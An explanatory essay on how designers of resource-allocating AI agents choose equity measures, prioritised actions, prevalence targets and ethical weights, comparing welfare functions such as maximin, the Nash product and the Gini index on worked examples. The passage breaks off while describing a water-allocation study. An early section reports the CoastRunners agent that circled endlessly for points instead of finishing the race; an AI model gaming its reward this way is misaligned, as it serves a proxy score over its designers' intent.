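# Setting moral objectives for AI agents that allocate resources: whose values define equity, good actions and how common they should be

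## What it means to give an agent a moral objective

A moral objective is a rule in a computer program that scores some outcomes or actions higher than others for ethical reasons. The need for one is clearest when a program divides something scarce, such as bank loans, hospital beds or water in a dry year. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a good division, and the program then applies that standard to cases its makers never see. The field that studies how to do this is called machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, described its concern as ensuring that machines behave acceptably toward their human users, and perhaps toward other machines.

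Machine ethics has its roots in fiction. In 1940 Isaac Asimov, tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, began writing about robots that followed three laws: do no harm to humans, obey them, and protect yourself, with earlier laws overriding later ones. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) recounted this history and brought the phrase "machine ethics" into use. By 2006, *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) could cite Peter Danielson's virtuous robots for virtual games and a symposium paper on a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. Programs that learn by trial and error became prominent later. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) found that the number of papers on them rose steadily from 2020 to a peak in 2023.

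### Agents, rewards and objective functions

In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses actions by itself in pursuit of an objective. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts what it does next. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the standard textbook: the reward signal "defines what are the good and bad events for the agent". After enough trials the agent has a policy, its full rule for choosing an action in each situation. The objective function is the formula that scores outcomes or behaviour and that the agent tries to maximise. For a learning agent, it is usually the total reward over the long run.

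Agents pursue the formula they are given, even when it differs from what their designers had in mind. Gabriel's example is an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its objective. It found that circling endlessly earned a high score, so it never finished the race. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, says this differs from delegating to a human because an employee has her own values, while a program's "values" are just the objective function that somebody programmed. This is most true of agents whose designers write the formula by hand. Language models pick up tendencies in training that nobody wrote into a formula.

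### Why an allocator cannot be neutral

An allocator is an agent that divides a resource among others (some papers call it a social planner), and a recipient is a person or agent who gets a share. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, give the allocator's task a general form. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the amounts that n recipients get, and let Uᵢ(dᵢ) be the benefit that recipient i draws from amount dᵢ. A welfare function W combines all these benefits into one score. The allocator then looks for the division that makes

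W(U₁(d₁), …, Uₙ(dₙ))

as large as possible, among the divisions that the budget and other limits permit. In their worked case a bank has 5,000 to lend and 200 applicants who each ask for up to 100. An applicant's benefit is the size of the loan times the predicted probability of repaying it.

Whatever W the designer picks, it gives every permitted division a score. Any two divisions are therefore ranked or tied, and a tie is also a judgement. Even a sum of benefits, which looks neutral because it weights everyone's benefits equally, rises when 1 unit is taken from a recipient who has 2 to give 1.1 to a recipient who has 18. Equal shares treat someone who needs little the same as someone who needs a great deal. A lottery avoids scoring distributions, but whoever chooses it has decided that need should not affect the result.

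An objective that aims only at accuracy, with no fairness term, also has distributive effects. Chen and Hooker trained an ordinary prediction model on a German dataset of 1,000 people rated as good or bad credit risks. It approved 82% of the older applicants and 70% of those under 35. Some of that gap reflects the data, since 76% of the older group and 65% of the younger had good ratings. But even among applicants who were good risks, the model approved 91% of the older and only 82% of the younger. The dataset is small and the figures varied by about four points between test runs, so the size of the gap is approximate, but its direction is enough to show the effect. When Chen and Hooker then had the bank maximise total expected benefit, older applicants received a larger share of the amount they requested than younger ones did. A welfare function with more concern for equity brought the groups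 closer together but reduced total lending.

A small example makes the problem easier to see. An allocator must choose among four distributions of benefit over three recipients:

| Distribution | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A has the largest total, C has the best outcome for the worst-off recipient, and only D gives everyone the same, although all three recipients would be better off under C than under D. B is not the best on any of these measures, but its total is only one unit smaller than A's and its poorest recipient gets more than twice as much as A's. Each of the four is best under some commonly used welfare function, so the allocator cannot choose between them from the table alone.

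### One allocator, or a population of agents

The bank and the four distributions belong to a setting in which one allocator decides for everybody and the recipients only receive. In the other common setting, many agents forage, share, take or bargain, and their combined actions determine the distribution. Vishwanath and colleagues found that equitable sharing among many agents was the only family of test problems in substantial use in their part of machine ethics. These problems range from abstract grid worlds, where agents may share or steal resources, to the distribution of water among several communities.

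To give a single allocator a moral objective, a designer only needs to score distributions. In a population of agents, a score for the whole society gives each agent little guidance, because the agent controls only its own behaviour. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes one solution, in which each agent's reward depends on comparing the society's current equity with what it would have been if that agent had not acted, so the agent learns from its own contribution. Another solution is to have a decision maker outside the population reward agents for behaving well.

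### The ultimatum game

Much of the research on fairness in populations uses the ultimatum game, which *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) still treats as the familiar model of fair behaviour. Two players have a sum of 1 to divide. The proposer offers the responder an amount p and keeps the rest. The responder refuses any offer below an acceptance threshold q. Both players get their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise.

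*Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) points to many experiments, in different countries and with varied incentives, in which people held to fairness even when it cost them money. Responders who cared only about money would instead accept any positive amount, and proposers who knew this would offer as little as they could.

Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021), in *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?*, reduce the game to two offers, a fair one of 0.5 and a low one of 0.1, with the same two values as thresholds. A strict responder, with a threshold of 0.5, turns down the low offer and so gives up 0.1 in order to deny the proposer 0.9. A lenient one accepts either offer. Each player is equally likely to be proposer or responder, which gives these average earnings per meeting for the player named on the left:

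| Player | Meets fair, strict | Meets fair, lenient | Meets low, strict | Meets low, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 0.5, strict | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Offers 0.5, lenient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Offers 0.1, strict | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Offers 0.1, lenient | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Suppose that everyone makes low offers and accepts them. Each player earns 0.5, and a newcomer with any other strategy earns less (0.25, 0.30 or 0.45), so players who imitate the most successful will not switch. Cimpeanu and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this state is stable. In a population of fair, strict players, each also earns 0.5, and a low offerer who joins them earns only 0.25. But lenient players who make fair offers earn as much in this population as strict ones, so they can multiply. Against these lenient players, a low offerer earns 0.70. With these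 payoffs, fair offers last only while enough responders refuse unfair ones, which complicates the designer's decision about what behaviour to encourage.

### The four choices

Whoever sets the objective for agents like these makes four choices, knowingly or not.

One part of a moral objective is the equity measure, a formula that scores how fair a distribution of benefits is. The Gini index, for example, measures inequality on a scale from 0, when all recipients have the same amount, to nearly 1, when one recipient has everything. Under another rule, maximin, the agent picks the option whose worst-off recipient does best.

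The designer also chooses prioritised actions, the types of action that the system will reward or promote as good. In the ultimatum game, these could be fair offers, refusals of low offers, or both, and Cimpeanu and colleagues treat these three options as separate policies for an outside investor. A bank's allocator could, for example, prioritise lending to disadvantaged applicants whose risk of default is somewhat higher.

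The designer must also decide how common the good behaviour should become. Prevalence is the share of agents, or of actions, that show the behaviour, and the prevalence target is the lowest share that the designer accepts as success. Papers rarely use these terms. Cimpeanu and colleagues write of a "minimum fairness" and test levels of 75%, 90% and 99% fair offers, while *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (2022) refers to "required standards of fairness". Studies of the prisoner's dilemma, where the good action is to cooperate, refer to the level of cooperation. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) uses the corresponding idea of norm adoption, where a norm is a behaviour that a society has adopted, and it emerges as more agents take it up. The share of agents and the share of actions are the same on a grid where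 every agent plays its four neighbours, but they can differ in a network where a few agents have far more partners than the rest, because a small unfair minority could make a large part of the offers.

The last element is the ethical weight, a number that sets how much the moral part of an objective counts relative to the rest. Chen and Hooker train one version of their loan model to minimise its prediction error minus λ times the welfare score. At λ = 0 the welfare score has no influence, and as λ grows, training favours welfare more at the expense of accuracy. Designers who add a moral term to a practical one without weighting either have implicitly chosen a weight of one.

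The choice of welfare function and the weight it is given, λ, interact. With a small λ, the two welfare functions that most emphasize equity clearly narrowed the gap between younger and older applicants, while the two that lean toward total benefit hardly did. With a larger λ, all four narrowed it. A designer who sets one without considering the other may get a very different allocator from the one intended. These choices may also go out of date. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* includes a test of whether agents can adapt when the reward changes after 2,000 steps, as if the society's morals had shifted.

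### What is right, who decides, and how to code it

Disputes about moral objectives often confuse three questions: what is right, who may decide it, and how to put the decision into code. Suppose the three recipients in the example vote, and C wins. The vote may authorise the allocator's owner to choose C, but it does not show that C is the fairest distribution. Equally, a sound argument for B would not give a philosopher the right to overrule the vote. The programmer still needs a formula that selects C here and gives sensible results in cases nobody voted on. If the formula favours the worst-off but gives them too little weight, the allocator will keep choosing A.

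Standing is the status of those whose values count when someone sets an agent's objective. Elicitation means finding out what those values are, by asking people or by observing their choices. Gabriel argues that learning an objective from human behaviour still leaves a moral question, because someone must decide whose behaviour the agent should learn from and whether the data should include people who act badly. He also argues that what people do cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do.

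Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a total over time, which suits moral theories that do the same, especially utilitarianism. Rights fit less easily, because a right forbids certain treatment of a person however large the gain to others. The choice of technical method could therefore narrow the moral options before anyone has discussed them. The review by Vishwanath and colleagues eases this worry somewhat, because it lists about as many papers using rule-based ethics as papers using ethics based on consequences. However, the reviewers often had to infer the theory because most papers did not state one, and encoding a rule in a reward is much weaker than a guarantee that the agent will never break it.

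LaCroix argues that a system can have an exact objective function and behave transparently while serving one group of people at the expense of others. Its technical success does not resolve the objections of the people it disadvantages. They would often have trouble finding out who was responsible, because most of the algorithms that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed came with no statement of who had decided right from wrong.

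## Measures of equity and the value judgements inside them

Economists and political philosophers devised most of the equity measures that AI researchers now use, and defended them with moral arguments. A designer who uses one of these formulas also relies on the argument behind it.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the benefits of n recipients. The table shows scores for the four distributions from the earlier example: A (2, 10, 18), B (5, 11, 13), C (7, 8, 12) and D (6, 6, 6). A higher score is better in every row except the Gini index.

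| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | u₁ + … + uₙ | 30 | 29 | 27 | 18 | A |
| Nash product | u₁ × … × uₙ | 360 | 715 | 672 | 216 | B |
| Maximin | smallest uᵢ | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | C |
| Gini index | gaps between all pairs ÷ (n × total) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 | D |
| Generalised Gini, weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 | w₁ × lowest + … + wₙ × highest | 7.3 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 6.0 | B |
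| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | (average of uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)) | 4.6 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 6.0 | C |
| Sufficiency, line at 6 | number of recipients with 6 or more | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | C or D |

In A, for example, the gaps between the recipients are 8, 8 and 16. Dividing their sum, 32, by 3 × 30 gives a Gini index of 0.36. The generalised Gini welfare function is calculated differently. It sorts the recipients from worst-off to best-off and adds up their benefits, giving each recipient less weight than the one before. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, also selects C. It compares the worst-off recipients first, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on.

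### Three axioms

Measures of equity can be compared by the general principles they satisfy. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) require three in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Efficiency means that the score rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means that the score stays the same when recipients swap places. Equity, defined by the Pigou-Dalton principle, means that the score rises when some benefit moves from a richer recipient to a poorer one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

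Suppose the allocator takes 1 from the best-off recipient in A and gives it to the worst-off, which produces (3, 10, 17). The sum is still 30, so by that measure nothing has improved. The Nash product rises from 360 to 510. All the measures here are impartial, but they differ on the other two axioms:

| Measure | Efficiency | Preference for transfers to the poor |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | yes | no, transfers make no difference |
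| Maximin | only when the worst-off gain | only when the worst-off receive the transfer |
| Leximin | yes | yes |
| Nash product (all benefits above 0) | yes | yes |
| Gini index | no | yes |
| Generalised Gini | yes | yes |
| Alpha-fairness, finite α above 0 (all benefits above 0) | yes | yes |
| Number above a line | only when someone crosses the line | no, a transfer can pull someone below it |

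The generalised Gini satisfies the axioms because its weights are positive, it sorts the recipients before weighting them, and the weights decrease. The axioms rule out D, since C gives everybody more, but the choice among A, B and C depends on the weights. Nearly equal weights select A, weights in the ratio 3:2:1 select B, and 4:2:1 selects C.

*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) cites an axiomatic foundation for the alpha-fairness family as a way to avoid arbitrary fairness criteria. The axioms justify the family, but someone still has to choose α.

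### The sum, and who gets what

The utilitarian sum assumes that a unit of benefit matters equally whoever receives it. The usual objection is that it ignores who gets what. *Ethical Frameworks for Strategic AI*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with an allocator that divides a budget of 100 among three agents. A share of x is worth x^0.3 to the first agent, x^0.5 to the second and x^0.8 to the third. Maximising the sum gives 96 to the third agent and 2, the smallest share the calculation allows, to each of the others.

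An allocator that maximises total benefit favours the agent that is best at turning resources into benefit. Amartya Sen criticised utilitarianism for this in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). If a disability means that someone gets less benefit from each unit of income, maximising total benefit gives that person less income than others, on top of the disability.

Utilitarians can partly answer this by noting that extra resources usually bring greater benefits to people who are worse off, as Parfit (1997) points out in *Equality and Priority*. When the resource is money, maximising the total benefit will therefore often favour the poor. But this depends on people being able to do similar things with the money, which is not true of the textbook's three agents.

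### Maximin and absolute priority

With the same three agents, maximin gives 80 to the first agent, 14 to the second and 6 to the third. The first agent's benefit rises from 1.2 to 3.7, while the third's drops from 38.5 to 4.2. Total benefit falls from 41 to 12.

The moral case for maximin comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Chen and Hooker summarise his difference principle as allowing inequality only as far as needed to improve the position of the worst-off. Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would protect themselves against the worst one.

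Critics object that maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority. It ranks (7, 7, 7) above (6.9, 100, 100), so a gain of 0.1 for one recipient outweighs a loss of 93 for each of the other two. Rawls intended the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for a doctor deciding how to treat patients. Many allocators do work much closer to the doctor's, so a designer who cites Rawls for a program that assigns hospital beds needs a further argument.

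Maximin also ignores everyone but the worst-off. It scores (7, 7, 12) and C the same, although the second recipient has less in the first. Leximin distinguishes the two, but it still gives the worst-off absolute priority.

Chen and Hooker describe a compromise in which the designer decides how far above the bottom a recipient can be and still count as disadvantaged. With Δ as that distance, the score is

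W = (n − 1)Δ + Σᵢ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min),

where u_min is the lowest benefit. At Δ = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and for a large enough Δ it ranks distributions as maximin does. In the running example the choice jumps from A to C as Δ passes 4, and B never wins. Chen and Hooker suggest that Δ may be easier to interpret than α, which seems right, since a bank can at least discuss who counts as disadvantaged. However, recipients within Δ of the bottom affect the score only through the worst-off among them. Chen and Hooker's own version uses leximin in place of maximin for this reason.

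### The Nash product and alpha-fairness

In his theory of bargaining, John Nash showed that the Nash product follows from four conditions on a reasonable bargain, including efficiency and symmetry between the parties. Another of the four, scale invariance, is useful when nobody knows how to compare one recipient's benefits with another's. Suppose the first recipient's benefits are measured in units a tenth of the size, which makes the numbers ten times larger. The sum now selects C instead of A, but the Nash product still selects B because every distribution's product has risen by the same factor.

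A drawback of multiplying recipients' benefits together is that only proportional changes matter. Doubling the benefit of a recipient who has 2 counts as much as doubling that of a recipient who has 200, which many people would call unfair to the first. A single recipient with nothing also reduces the product to zero, however well the others do.

Some researchers avoid the zero by adding a constant to every benefit, which is also a value judgement. In the running example, B still has the highest product when 5 is added to each benefit, but A has the highest when 50 is added, because the larger constant makes the differences between recipients small relative to the numbers being multiplied.

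A measure can change the outcome even when agents never train on it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compared several kinds of learning agents in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The configuration selected for the largest total harvest produced 1,405 apples with five agents and had a Nash welfare of 65. The configuration selected for Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, 4% fewer, but divided them far more evenly and had a Nash welfare of 270. The totals vary widely between runs (the 1,405 has a margin of 316), so the loss of apples may not be real.

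The alpha-fairness family includes the sum, the Nash product and maximin as special cases. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, define it as

W_α(u) = ((1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

with the geometric mean at α = 1 and the smallest benefit as α goes to infinity. The result is in the same units as the benefits themselves. It is the amount that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution:

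| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| infinity (maximin) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Anthony Atkinson introduced this equal-share equivalent in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970). He argued that the standard indices of inequality already contain judgements about social welfare, and that economists would do better to state them openly. In his family of indices, the parameter α expresses that judgement. A small gain for someone who has 5 counts 2^α times as much as the same gain for someone who has 10, so it counts equally at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. In the running example, A is best up to an α of about 0.2, B from there to about 1.3, and C above that. The seemingly technical choice between α = 1 and α = 1.5 therefore determines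 whether the worst-off recipient gets 5 or 7.

Atkinson's approach is open to the objection that nobody knows the right α. It makes the choice of α visible and easy to criticise, but doesn't determine which value is right.

### Levelling down

The Gini index is the only measure in the first table that ranks D alone at the top. It does not depend on total benefit, so (1, 1, 1) scores the same as (6, 6, 6). An allocator that minimised only the Gini index would move from C to D, although the three recipients would lose 1, 2 and 6.

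The moral view closest to the index is what Parfit calls telic egalitarianism, which holds that "it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others." He introduces the appeal of equality with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to a city, where a child with a painful handicap would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy sibling would flourish. Parfit sets the healthy child's well-being at 20 and the handicapped child's at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. Nagel calls choosing the city egalitarian because it gives priority to the worse-off child, even though the other child would gain more from the suburb. The sum and the Nash product are higher in the suburb, while maximin, the Gini index and, very narrowly, alpha-fairness at α = 2 rank the city above it.

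Parfit then sets out what he calls the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. A natural disaster that reduced the better-off to everyone else's level would therefore be good in one way, and so would blinding the sighted, even though it did nothing for the blind. Many people find it absurd to call such changes good in any way, and D is a mild example of one.

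Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. They can say that D is better than C in one way but much worse overall, so the allocator should choose C. This answers the practical worry, but Parfit (2012) still objects to the claim that levelling down is good in any way at all. He argues that a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

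Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, holds that egalitarians can resist the objection. He believes its force comes from a hidden assumption that one outcome can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He thinks there are counterexamples to this assumption that have nothing to do with equality. Parfit responds that levelling down seems pointless whether or not we accept the assumption. The dispute is then about whether fairness can have value when it benefits nobody.

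Deontic egalitarians do not claim that equal outcomes are better. They think inequality is unjust when somebody brings it about wrongly, for instance by denying some people their share, and that a natural disaster does nothing to promote justice. This view suits allocators because a person or company is responsible for whatever distribution they produce. It could give an owner a reason to treat recipients equally even if D is not a better outcome than C.

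The priority view, which Parfit brought into the debate, holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how well off others are. Alpha-fairness is a natural way to formalise this view because each recipient's contribution, before averaging, depends only on that recipient's own benefit. By contrast, the generalised Gini weights each recipient's benefit according to how many others are worse off.

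Parfit's example of a divided world illustrates the priority view. Half of humanity is at 100 and the other half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists, so the inequality can't cause envy or conflict. The question is whether it would be better if everyone were at 145, even though the average would be lower. Under alpha-fairness, the unequal world is as good as one with everyone at 145.7 when α is 0.5, and as good as one with everyone at 141.4 when α is 1. Someone who accepts α = 1 can therefore prefer the equal world without believing that inequality is bad in itself.

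Since the score rises with every benefit, no positive α makes D better than C. A critic can reply that the extra weight on the badly off is also a value that nobody enjoys, so priority may not entirely avoid the problem. But unlike the Gini index, it chooses correctly between C and D. The practical danger is in evaluation, where a team that reports only the Gini index will record a move from C to D as progress.

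### Sufficiency

Harry Frankfurt rejects both equality and Atkinson's sliding scale. In *On Inequality* (2015) he writes, "What is morally important is that each should have enough." If everyone has enough, he sees nothing troubling in some people being richer than others. Few people deny that it matters whether everyone has enough. Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency is controversial because it also claims that equality and priority for the worse off stop mattering above that point.

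*Why not More Equality?* explains that this puzzles people who start from a presumption of equality, because sufficiency tolerates inequalities above the line even when they have no special justification such as effort or free choice. With the line at 5, for instance, B, C and D count as equally good, although the recipients in B have 5, 11 and 13.

The formula also has a problem with recipients below the line. If the line is 10, A and B each have two recipients with enough, while C has only one. Counting those recipients ranks A and B equally, even though A's third recipient has only 2, because the count treats someone who just misses the line the same as someone who has almost nothing. A designer can add up the shortfalls instead, which gives 8 for A, 5 for both B and C, and 12 for D. This gives more weight to the very poor, but it leaves B and C tied. With either method, the result depends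 mostly on where the designer sets the line, as it does when the designer uses the share of recipients above the line as a target.

### The AI Economist

Many designers want both equality and a large total, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply them. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) did this in *The AI Economist*, where they trained a program to set taxes in a simulated economy. Four agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. Their skills differed, so the least skilled agent earned 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earned 22.2.

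Each run lasted 1,000 steps and had ten tax periods. At the start of each period a planner set rates for seven income brackets, and at the end the simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learned to increase their own utility, which rose with their coins and fell with their labour. The planner learned at the same time, and its reward was the change in

equality × productivity.

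Productivity was the total number of coins. Equality was 1 − G × n/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents and G is the Gini index of how the coins are distributed among them. The factor n/(n − 1) makes equality 0 when one agent owns all the coins.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an untaxed market, the 2018 US federal income tax rates and a formula for optimal taxes by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner's product of equality and productivity was 16% higher than that of the Saez formula, which came second. Equality was 47% higher under the planner than in the untaxed market, and productivity was 11% lower.

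The comparison somewhat favoured the planner, because it was trained on the product while the Saez formula was designed for another objective. Zheng and colleagues applied the formula with people weighted in inverse proportion to their incomes. When human participants earned real money in the simulation, the planner did about as well as the Saez formula on the product and better on a welfare score that gives poorer people more weight.

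In the running example the product gives 14 for A, 21 for B, 22 for C and 18 for D, so C wins. That looks like a sensible compromise, but a little algebra shows what it involves. For three recipients,

equality × total = 2 × lowest + 1 × middle + 0 × highest.

In C this is 14 + 8 = 22. The formula is a generalised Gini whose last weight is zero. In the four-agent economy the weights, from poorest to richest, are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. An extra coin for the richest agent adds nothing to the planner's score unless taxes transfer some of it to the others. The product therefore violates the efficiency axiom, even though productivity is one of its two factors.

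Combining the same two numbers in other ways changes the result. Squaring equality before multiplying makes D the best, by 18.0 to 17.9 over C. Squaring the total makes B the best. Adding equality to the total makes A the best, because equality is never more than 1. Without the correction factor, B and C tie at 23.7. This uncorrected form ranks distributions the same way as a measure Sen proposed in 1976, average income multiplied by one minus the Gini index.

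None of these is a neutral way to balance equality against output. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged this and listed utilitarian, Rawlsian and income-weighted objectives that the planner could have used.

### Generalised Gini in reinforcement learning

Recent work on fair reinforcement learning often uses the generalised Gini directly. This is technically difficult because a learning agent normally adds up rewards one step at a time, while the measure applies to what each recipient has at the end. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that can give 1 unit to either of two recipients. The unit should go to the second recipient if they already have 10 and 2, but to the first if they have 2 and 10. The agent's surroundings may be identical in both cases, so it has to keep a record of what each recipient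 has received.

Their method leaves a trained agent as it is and adds a second network that scores actions by their effect on welfare. The agent then becomes more likely to take the actions with high scores. One test was a farming game with four crops, where fairness meant harvesting all of them. The results for agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, were:

| Agent | Total reward | Reward from the least-harvested crop | Reward from the most-harvested crop |
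|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on total reward | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Same agent with welfare scores added | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on the generalised Gini | 483 | 52 | 203 |

Adding the welfare scores raised the total but did almost nothing for the neglected crop. Training on the generalised Gini helped that crop considerably but reduced the total by 31%. Training on the same measure with A2C, another common algorithm, left the least-harvested crop at zero. A fair objective therefore did not always produce a fair agent, though the test had only five runs per algorithm.

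Other researchers use the generalised Gini only to describe their results. *LEMUR* (2026) reports it for agents that learn from teachers with conflicting preferences, but treats the choice of welfare function as a normative question for separate study.

### Fair expectations or fair results

When outcomes involve chance, a designer also has to decide whether to measure equity before or after the chance event. Suppose the allocator picks distribution A and draws lots for who gets 2, who gets 10 and who gets 18. Each recipient can expect 10 on average, so expected benefits are equal, even though one recipient will end up with 2. Measured by expected benefits, the lottery beats B, C and D on every measure that satisfies efficiency.

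Fairness of expected outcomes, or ex-ante fairness, applies the welfare function to the average outcomes (W(E[u])). Expected fairness, a form of ex-post fairness, applies the welfare function to each possible outcome and then averages the results (E[W(u)]). Under maximin, the lottery over A scores 10 on ex-ante fairness and 2 on expected fairness, while C without a lottery scores 7 on both.

Papers differ on whether they measure equity in expected or actual outcomes, and readers can easily miss the difference. The Nash objective in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) multiplies expected benefits. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the Rawlsian limiting case takes the lowest of the agents' expected returns from a given starting state, so it protects the agent with the worst prospects, who is not necessarily the one who ends up worst off. *Ex-ante versus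 Ex-post* (2026) compares the highest expected cost with the expected value of the highest cost. It also distinguishes the second measure, which is an average, from a stricter ex-post requirement that every possible result be fair.

Randomness helps with ex-ante fairness. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that giving each item to a recipient drawn at random is exactly fair in expectation, meaning that nobody expects to prefer another's share. But randomising can't improve on the best fixed rule if every possible result has to be fair. In their work on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues similarly found that agents that randomise can be fairer than those that don't, because the study's measure of fairness applies to expected returns.

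In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, the same group argues that only the welfare of expected returns can properly guarantee fairness. But their central theorem is about expected welfare, which they then treat as equivalent. The two are equal if the outcome is certain, but not in general. For a measure that favours equality, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns, and in the lottery above it is much lower.

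Which one is right depends on whether recipients actually end up with the average. An allocator that shares out water every week can make up for a bad week, so a recipient's average over the year fairly describes what they got. A patient who loses a draw for the only intensive-care bed doesn't get another chance. A lottery may still be the fairest procedure there, as Parfit allows for goods that can't be divided, but equal chances don't make the results equal.

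The choice also affects what an allocator can achieve. Dütting and colleagues studied allocators that divide a budget among recipients who arrive one by one, learning each recipient's potential benefit only on arrival. They compared these allocators with a "prophet" who knows all the benefits in advance. If the allocator knows the probabilities, it can always reach at least half of the prophet's ex-ante welfare, whatever the value of α. For ex-post welfare, it can reach at least 19% when α is below 1. At α = 1, an equal split of the budget does as well as the prophet.

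When α is above 1, the ex-post guarantee falls to 1/n, which an equal split already achieves. With 100 recipients, that is 1% of what the prophet could achieve. Dütting and colleagues explain that large benefits for some recipients then hardly make up for a very small benefit to another, and the allocator can't tell in advance who that will be. For the same values of α, if the allocator has only past samples to go on, no finite number of them raises the ex-ante guarantee above 1/n either. These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. But a designer who wants strong protection for the worst-off in every single result will probably need better forecasts, or the freedom to wait until all the claims are in.

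## Equity of what, among whom and from which starting point

A measure of equity turns a list of numbers into a score, but the designer has to decide which good the numbers count, whose amounts to include, whether to add what recipients had beforehand, and how long a period to cover. Two allocators with the same formula can rank the same options in opposite orders if their designers make any of these choices differently.

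### Money, satisfaction or what people can do

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) pointed out that even utilitarians favour equality of a kind. A utilitarian dividing a cake moves slices from one person to another until the next crumb would bring everyone the same extra satisfaction. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi saw this as equal treatment of everyone's interests. If everyone got the same satisfaction from the same slice, the method would also leave them equally satisfied overall. Sen called this equality "egalitarianism by serendipity", because people differ in how much satisfaction they get from a slice.

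Rawls's difference principle applies to what he called primary goods, which include basic liberties, rather than to income alone or satisfaction. A designer who applies maximin to the rewards of learning agents therefore uses Rawls's rule with a different measure. Sen proposed counting capabilities, meaning what people can actually do with the goods and services available to them.

Suppose an allocator has 12 units of money for two recipients. One turns each unit of money into 1 unit of mobility, while the other uses a wheelchair and gets half a unit. Equal money means 6 each, which gives them 6 and 3 units of mobility. Equal mobility means giving 8 to the wheelchair user and 4 to the other recipient, so both have 4 units of mobility. The equal-money division has a Gini index of 0, or perfect equality, when the index is calculated on money and 0.17 when it is calculated on mobility. For the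 equal-mobility division, the scores are reversed. Measuring satisfaction could change the answer again, since a cheerful wheelchair user may report being content with very little.

Money is much easier to observe than capability, and designers often use whatever the records contain. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, gives several examples of such stand-ins for welfare: quality-adjusted life years in medicine, a severity score for patients who need a liver, and a vulnerability score for homeless people. He notes concerns about the validity of the vulnerability score.

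### Persons, villages and groups

In *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024) trained an allocator to distribute water in a simulated drought. A tanker truck carries up to 60,000 litres at a time from a reservoir to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 inhabitants. Each move takes about an hour, during which the villages consume water, using more per head when they have plenty.

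The allocator's reward after each move is the equity of the new situation, defined as 1 minus the Gini index of the water available to each person. The index covers 2,335 people, of whom 1,050 live in the largest village and 25 in the smallest.

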